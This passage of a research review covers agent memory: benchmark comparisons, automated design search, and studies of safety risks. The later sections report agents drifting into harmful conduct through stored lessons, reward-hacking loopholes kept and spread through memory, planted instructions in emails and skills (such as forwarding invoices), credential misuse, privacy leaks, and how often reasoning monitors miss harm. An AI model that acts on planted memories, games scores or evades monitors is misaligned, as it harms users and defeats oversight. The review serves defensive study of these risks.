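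Some of what was in the small folder may have been wrong. After failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses, caught it immediately, and stored a rule to change the timing after three failures. The new timing may have helped, or the catch may have been luck.

The badges are weak evidence that memory helped, because Fable 5 is a much more capable model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have played better even without notes. The comparison does show how note-taking changed between the two models. To measure how much the notes helped, Anthropic would have to run Fable 5 with an empty folder, or with notes in Sonnet 3.7's style.

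### Why notes can help and still lose to full context

Anthropic's results don't necessarily conflict with those in the benchmark paper by Asawa and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Anthropic tested notes against no memory, while Asawa and colleagues tested them against the complete history. Notes can be much better than no memory and still leave out something that the full history contains.

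Anthropic also used only the database task, where the benchmark paper had already found that memory helped. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 43.6% on that task, compared with an average of 23.9% across all six. The newest Claude model in the paper was Opus 4.7, which Anthropic says did not yet complete the learning loop. Newer models may write notes good enough to match full context, but they may also make better use of a full history. Running Opus 5.5 on all six tasks with notes, with full context and with neither would show which effect is larger.

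The space available in the context window matters too. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with long conversations that required an agent to use tools. When a conversation outgrew the context limit, software cut its oldest part but kept the memory. The table compares DeepSeek-V3.2 without memory to the same model with the best of 15 memory methods.

| Limit (tokens) | Success without memory (%) | Success with the best memory method (%) |
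|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 28.5 | 43.0 |
| 32,000 | 35.5 | 49.5 |
| 64,000 | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| 128,000 | 39.5 | 48.0 |

The best of the 15 memory methods added about 14 points when much of the history was missing and about 8 when more of it was present. Choosing the best method after the fact exaggerates these gains, but the trend is plausible. At the largest context limit, six of the 15 methods did worse than no memory. The methods kept notes within a single job, which is closer to compaction than to learning across sessions, but the same trade-off should apply to an agent whose past sessions no longer fit in its context window.

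### Which form suits which task

EvoMemBench also tests memory across separate tasks. An earlier benchmark, Evo-Memory, tested how memory develops over a stream of tasks, including both what an agent knows and how it acts. EvoMemBench adds tests of memory within a single task, and its data is public. Wang and colleagues say Evo-Memory's data was not released.

Its tests of action cover tool use, web search and ALFWorld's household tasks. Within each group, the agent keeps its memory from one task to the next. The table pools the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 using six of the methods, chosen to cover the main forms of storage.

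| Success rate (%) | Tool use (200 tasks) | Web search (270) | Household tasks (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 45.0 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| Past cases found by meaning (Qwen3-Emb-4B) | 65.5 | 70.0 | 75.5 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 68.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| List of advice (ACE) | 43.0 | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| Workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | 54.5 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| Functions (SkillWeaver) | 46.5 | 68.1 | 67.0 |
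| Linked notes (A-MEM) | 56.5 | 73.3 | 82.0 |

Past cases did well on tool use, where similar calls with similar settings recur. For example, an agent that has booked a flight before can copy most of the earlier call. On household tasks, linked notes did best, while cases, lessons and workflows performed about equally well. SkillWeaver's functions barely helped anywhere, even on web search, although SkillWeaver was designed for websites.

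Wang and colleagues group the methods into families and conclude that the best family depends on the kind of task. By their average rankings, searching past cases is best for tool use, general long-term memory for web search, and procedural memory for household tasks. But the form of storage matters less than these rankings suggest, and the details of a particular system matter more, because differences within a family are often larger than those between families. ReasoningBank and ACE, both procedural, are 25 points apart on tool use. ACE scored poorly there mostly because of one set of 50 stock-trading tasks, on which it succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 54% for the agent without memory.

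The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of memory. Gemini 3 Flash without memory completed 69.5% of the tool tasks, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.2 did with its best memory. But Gemini 3 Flash completed only 54.5% of the household tasks, so a developer could not simply switch models instead of using memory.

The researchers also tested whether memory from one setting helped in another. They froze the memory before moving the agent to the new setting. The benefits carried over fairly consistently between tool-use settings, which share steps such as checking the result of one call before making the next. The benefits carried over less reliably between types of household task, and memory sometimes made the agent perform worse.

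### Is memory more useful on hard tasks?

Another part of EvoMemBench gives an agent several questions that depend on the same unfamiliar material, such as a set of rules. Wang and colleagues found that memory helped on hard questions but not on easy ones. On the easy set, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 52.1% without memory and at most 50.0% with it. On the hard set, it scored 0.0% without memory and 13.0% with ACE.

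This finding is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers sorted the material by how well DeepSeek-V3.2 had done on it without memory. The hard set therefore contains whatever the model happened to fail, and the easy set includes some lucky successes. Even without memory, a second run would probably have scored above zero on the hard set and below 52.1% on the easy set. Averaging the easy, medium and hard sets removes most of this effect. The memory methods then range from 1.5 points below the agent without memory to 3.2 points above it, with ACE highest.

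A fairer test would sort the tasks using a separate run or a different model. Memory might still help most on hard tasks, because there is more to gain on them and because irrelevant memories can distract an agent from a task it could already do.

### Finding out which step failed

A low gain can mean that the agent stored the wrong thing, failed to retrieve the right thing, or ignored it. Continual-ARC, the test behind Lorica's example of an agent that chose entries before seeing each puzzle, can separate the first two causes. It brings back kinds of puzzle after the agent has had a chance to learn their rules. In Lorica's figures, the store held the right rule for 154 of these returns, but the agent saw it on only 40 of them.

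Writing better rules would not have helped with the other 114 returns. A developer who saw only the gain score could have spent months improving the wrong part. A benchmark can avoid this by recording, for each task, whether a useful entry existed, whether it reached the context window, and whether the agent then succeeded.

### Seven systems under one agent

Published memory systems are hard to compare because each usually comes with its own agent, model and benchmarks. *MemEvolve* compares seven of them using the same agent, Flash-Searcher, and the same model, GPT-5-mini. The three benchmarks, GAIA, xBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, require an agent to research answers, mostly on the web. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

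| Success rate (%) | GAIA | xBench | WebWalkerQA | Tasks solved, of 435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 69.1 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 304 |
| Voyager | 69.7 | 68.0 | 73.5 | 308 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 67.3 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 305 |
| DiLu | 66.7 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 303 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 68.5 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 302 |
| ExpeL | 66.1 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 291 |
| MemEvolve's own design | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 322 |

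The two systems not shown solved 303 and 304 tasks. None of the seven beat the agent without memory on all three benchmarks, and six finished within four tasks of it, a difference that chance could produce. ExpeL did worse on all three. Its prompts were written for household tasks and short questions, and the paper suggests they don't suit long research.

Several of the seven systems did produce large gains on the tasks they were built for. But research questions on these benchmarks have less in common with one another than 40 questions about one database do, so the agent learns less from one question that it can use on the next. MemEvolve's design was also adjusted for this kind of work, while the seven systems were not adjusted for it.

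### Searching for a memory design

That design came from an automated search. MemEvolve treats each of a memory system's four operations as code and has a language model rewrite it. The search has two loops.

In the inner loop, the design stays fixed and the agent learns. It starts with an empty memory, works through a batch of tasks, and adds to its memory as it goes. In the outer loop, the design itself changes:

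1. Software ranks the candidate designs by success, cost and speed. A design ranks below another if it is no better on any of the three and worse on at least one, and ties go to the more successful design.
2. The best design survives.
3. A model reads records of the agent's attempts with that design and lists its faults, such as failing to find useful entries or storing too much.
4. The model writes three new versions that address these faults, and each goes through the inner loop from an empty memory.

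Emptying the memory each time prevents a later design from looking better only because it inherited more experience. Each batch has 60 tasks, including 20 from the previous round so that the software can compare rounds.

One search began with Agent-KB, a system that could not add new experience as it worked. In the first round, a design that split each attempt into nine kinds of skill lost to a simpler one that stored attempts at four levels of detail and used a model to filter out irrelevant entries. By the third round, the winning design stored tools as well as written lessons and periodically cleaned up its store.

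The researchers ran the search on TaskCraft, a relatively simple benchmark, and then tested the finished designs elsewhere without changing them. With Flash-Searcher and GPT-5-mini, the evolved design beat the agent without memory by 3.5 to 5 points on the three research benchmarks. It also worked with models not used in the search.

| Success rate on WebWalkerQA (%) | No memory | Evolved design | Gain |
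|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 71.2 | 74.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 52.4 | 69.4 | 17.1 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 17.06% is Kimi K2's gain in percentage points. It is an outlier, since the same model gained only two points on xBench. Kimi K2 with memory still scored slightly lower than GPT-5-mini without it, just as agent B remained behind agent A.

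It is less clear whether the design transfers as well in tests by other researchers. Wang and colleagues included MemEvolve in EvoMemBench, using DeepSeek-V3.2. It raised success on WebWalkerQA from 61.2% to 65.3%, but scored 73% on xBench, compared with 74% without memory. On tool use it reached 57.5%, well above the 45.0% without memory but below ReasoningBank and a plain search of past cases. Overall, it ranked in the lower half of the memory methods. A search over memory designs can find one that suits one kind of task, but these results give little reason to prefer it to a good hand-made design on other kinds.

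In the MemEvolve tests, the evolved design cost about the same per task as no memory (8.5 cents compared with 8.6 on GAIA, for example) but took 32% to 48% longer, depending on the benchmark. Neither figure includes the search for the design. Three rounds, each testing three new designs on 60 tasks apiece, come to 540 attempts. At 4 to 14 cents an attempt, the range in these tests, the search would cost roughly \$20 to \$75, plus the cost of diagnosing and rewriting the designs. This is cheap with a small model, but it would grow in proportion for an agent whose tasks cost several dollars each.

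## Harmful and planted lessons

A memory store can raise an agent's score while making its behaviour worse, because the agent keeps whatever raises the score. Suppose customers rate a service agent. The agent grants an unreasonable refund, gets a top rating, and stores the lesson that refunds please customers. The lesson is true of ratings, so the checks that catch accidental errors in distillation would miss it. But the company wanted good service, and the agent has learned to get high ratings by giving away the company's money. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally that selection favours capability over safety whenever the score leaves safety out.

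### Drift without an attacker

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without the record, it never did. In one medical case, it offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and deep breathing.

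The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the figure measures how readily models follow a bad precedent, not how often one arises. In a separate simulation, Qwen2.5-72B built its own record over 100 rounds of customer service. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated, shortly after the model had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Lessons from ordinary work can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and distilling strategies from them. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context window. The share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as reference brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9% and reduced bad decisions in the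 40 cases to 51.4%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in seven models whose experience came entirely from harmless tasks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks, Agent Workflow Memory raised the share of tasks the agent carried out from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. With ReasoningBank, GPT-4o reached 51%, but only 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the lessons, so most of the increase came from the lessons' content. The substitute text had little effect here, whereas filler in the tampering study often raised task success as much as real lessons did. Lessons may therefore make an agent more likely to act even when they add little to its success.

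Some of the increase occurred because the agent became more competent, not more willing to do harm. Memory sometimes just helped it format its commands properly, so it completed a harmful task it would otherwise have attempted and failed. This explained 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's newly unsafe outcomes on household tasks, but only 9% on BrowserART.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, as personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory procedures or skills. The revisions raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. They also led to safety failures in 43.9% of 720 tests, compared with none for the same agents without revisions. However, software had searched for tests that would show this contrast. Across every test version the search tried, the agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts with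 revisions and 833 times without. The increase is still clear, but most of the failures would probably have happened anyway. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when the caller asked it to.

Memory can also preserve cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a word game ten times with memory carried over. The game had a hidden loophole, which GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), they picked up ways to cheat on coding tests from a shared record of submissions and scores. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most susceptible models, and Claude Opus 5 was less susceptible.

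### Memories and skills that outsiders plant

Agents also store what they read in emails, web pages and shared files, some of which are written to mislead them. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

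They planted one such text in the first task of a sequence and ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. With simple wording, the agent later did what the attacker wanted at least once in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the system. In another test, the store already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, which competed with the planted text for retrieval. The attacker then succeeded in at most 5% of later tasks, but with one system still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

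A planted entry can also multiply, because when the agent acts on it and records what it did, the new record repeats the instruction. In about 40% of the later tasks where an agent using the memory system A-MEM retrieved planted material, it retrieved such copies, sometimes alongside the original. Deleting the original would leave the copies in place. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that storing and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but also gives planted entries more chances to take effect.

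Public skills carry a similar risk. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 of them and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, most of them designed to steal data. That is fewer than three in a thousand, though the scanner may have missed some. Of the 400, 262 were in three registries that run their own security checks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that uninstalling a malicious skill may not be enough, because the skill may already have written to a file that the agent loads in every session, such as `CLAUDE.md`. The agent cannot tell that text from the user's own instructions.

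### One user's problem or everyone's

A false personal memory mostly harms the user it describes, while a false shared lesson reaches everyone who uses the memory store. If someone plants a wrong account number for a user's landlord, that user may lose a month's rent. But if the store contains a false lesson that the payments app now returns all transactions on one page, every user with more than 20 transactions could get a wrong total that looks normal.

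Sharing can also expose private information. After the payments episode, the agent might store this lesson:

> Payments to the flatmates, Ana and Joe, continue on pages 3 and 4, so read every page.

Any other user whose agent retrieves the lesson could learn who this woman lives with. Only "read every page" is useful, so the private details are easy to remove. Private details are easier to overlook in a tool. The function `all_transactions` contains nothing about her, but if its test used her 63 real transactions instead of invented ones, every user would receive a record of her spending.

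Sometimes the lesson itself is private. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared store. The methods are useful to colleagues but may reveal the direction of unpublished work. A filter also can't rely on one list of private topics, because people disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) therefore tests for leaks using each simulated user's own privacy preferences, taken from survey responses.

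Shared stores also have benefits. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, adding a shared store alongside private ones raised task completeness from 58.9% to 65.5%. But the rate at which information became visible to someone who should not see it rose from 11.0% to 36.5%. The rate was 10.1% with private memory alone. Privacy instructions did not eliminate the leaks.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 logins from 99 simulated users. A search of the pool returned someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but agents rarely used it unless the user's own login was missing and the memory presented one other person's login as the user's own. In that test, seven models used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. In separate comparisons, adding the owner's name to each entry reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to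 one. However, each model then completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was correct, and naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse.

Ordinary task scores can miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using another person's account.

### Recording where an entry came from

Planted entries come from outside, so one defence is to record each entry's source and restrict what outside entries can do. Motwani (2026) tested this in *Ask, Forget, Repair* with six models acting as an office assistant over 60 sessions. In one version, the model saw a label showing whether an entry came from the user or an outside document. In another, the software also enforced the labels, so an outside entry could not trigger a payment or send data until the user confirmed it. The middle columns show how often a planted item later caused a wrong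 action. The last column shows how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attack and no defence.

| Model | No defence (%) | Labels shown (%) | Labels enforced (%) | Completed without asking, no defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 |
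| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 |

With enforcement, the figure in the last column fell to 86% for every model, a drop of 3 to 14 points. The agent needed one exchange with the user before it could rely on each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent needs, not on how many requests it handles.

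Trust labels without enforcement caused more problems for the cautious models. When consolidation merged the user's answers with untrusted entries on the same subject, it labelled the merged entry untrusted, so the agent asked the same question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved this.

These results are probably optimistic. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. The few attacks that succeeded against Llama did so because the user wrongly approved requests for confirmation, and the success rate rose to 15% when the user approved half of the harmful requests. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports that a similar defence blocked all 1,152 attempts drawn from four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time against undefended agents. Agents with the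 defence completed as many legitimate tasks as those without it, but Motwani notes that users had to confirm some of them.

Source labels would not stop the refund lesson, however. The agent learned it from its own work with a real customer.

### Checking, separating and undoing

Automatic filters add little to token use but can remove memories without good reason. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on conversations that contained no attack. Alone or combined, they increased token use by at most 4.5% and caused no detectable loss of accuracy. Two of them never removed anything. One of the others withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 such removals found good reason for only two.

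Models are also unreliable at reviewing code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular public software projects, producing 371 test samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. None of the six models refused more than 7.3% of the samples. Explicitly asking for a safety check raised refusals to about 69% for the two models with reported results.

Checks on skills can continue after a skill enters the library. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, had agents write skills while working through a mix of harmful and harmless tasks, then gave them harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method saved unsafe steps, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The table compares defences for one agent, with results averaged over two skill-writing methods.

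| Defence | Harm in new session (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Remove skills that are not useful | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| Check safety when saving and retrieving skills | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| Same checks, but protect useful steps | 5.3 | 52.0 |

The last version tests a repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, and temporarily quarantines the original if the repair fails. Most of the reduction in harm came from ordinary housekeeping, which also raised task completion. The safety checks reduced harm further but lost the gain in task completion. Each row covers only 150 tasks in the new sessions, so the difference between 8.0% and 4.0% is six tasks.

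So and colleagues found that only a separate store for each user completely prevented leaks between users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents share experience but keep preferences private, with consent and safeguards against leaks, so that each agent doesn't have to learn everything for itself. None of these experiments measured how well people review lessons before sharing them.

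Rollback depends on records of where each entry came from. When Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item, all the planted items disappeared from stores with source labels. In stores without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that had been saved remained, because the agent's notes did not include their source. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate entries were removed with them. The labels covered whole sessions, so a correct fact noted in the same session as a planted one would probably be removed too.

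### Is readable memory easier to control?

A developer can find and delete a bad entry in a text memory, or empty the whole store. Undoing a change in a model's weights is less precise. When Shao and colleagues gave safety training to a model that had become less safe by training itself, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

But this advantage shrinks as the store grows. At two minutes an entry, reviewing 5,000 entries would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, and the agent would keep adding more. Reviewers may also miss harmful entries that they do read. Mao and colleagues had a model rate how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer, and most of these steps scored near 4 out of 5.

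Drift is even harder to detect by reading the entries. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, every entry came from a harmless task, yet retrieving more of them made the agent less safe. A reviewer could correctly approve each entry and still miss the combined effect. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agent refuse more legitimate requests.

Readable memory is therefore most useful when someone has already noticed a problem and the store records where its entries came from. To notice drift, a developer has to test the whole store by giving the agent the same harmful requests with and without its memory. Das and colleagues also tried monitoring the agent's written reasoning. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs that involved skills, because the reasoning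 can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.
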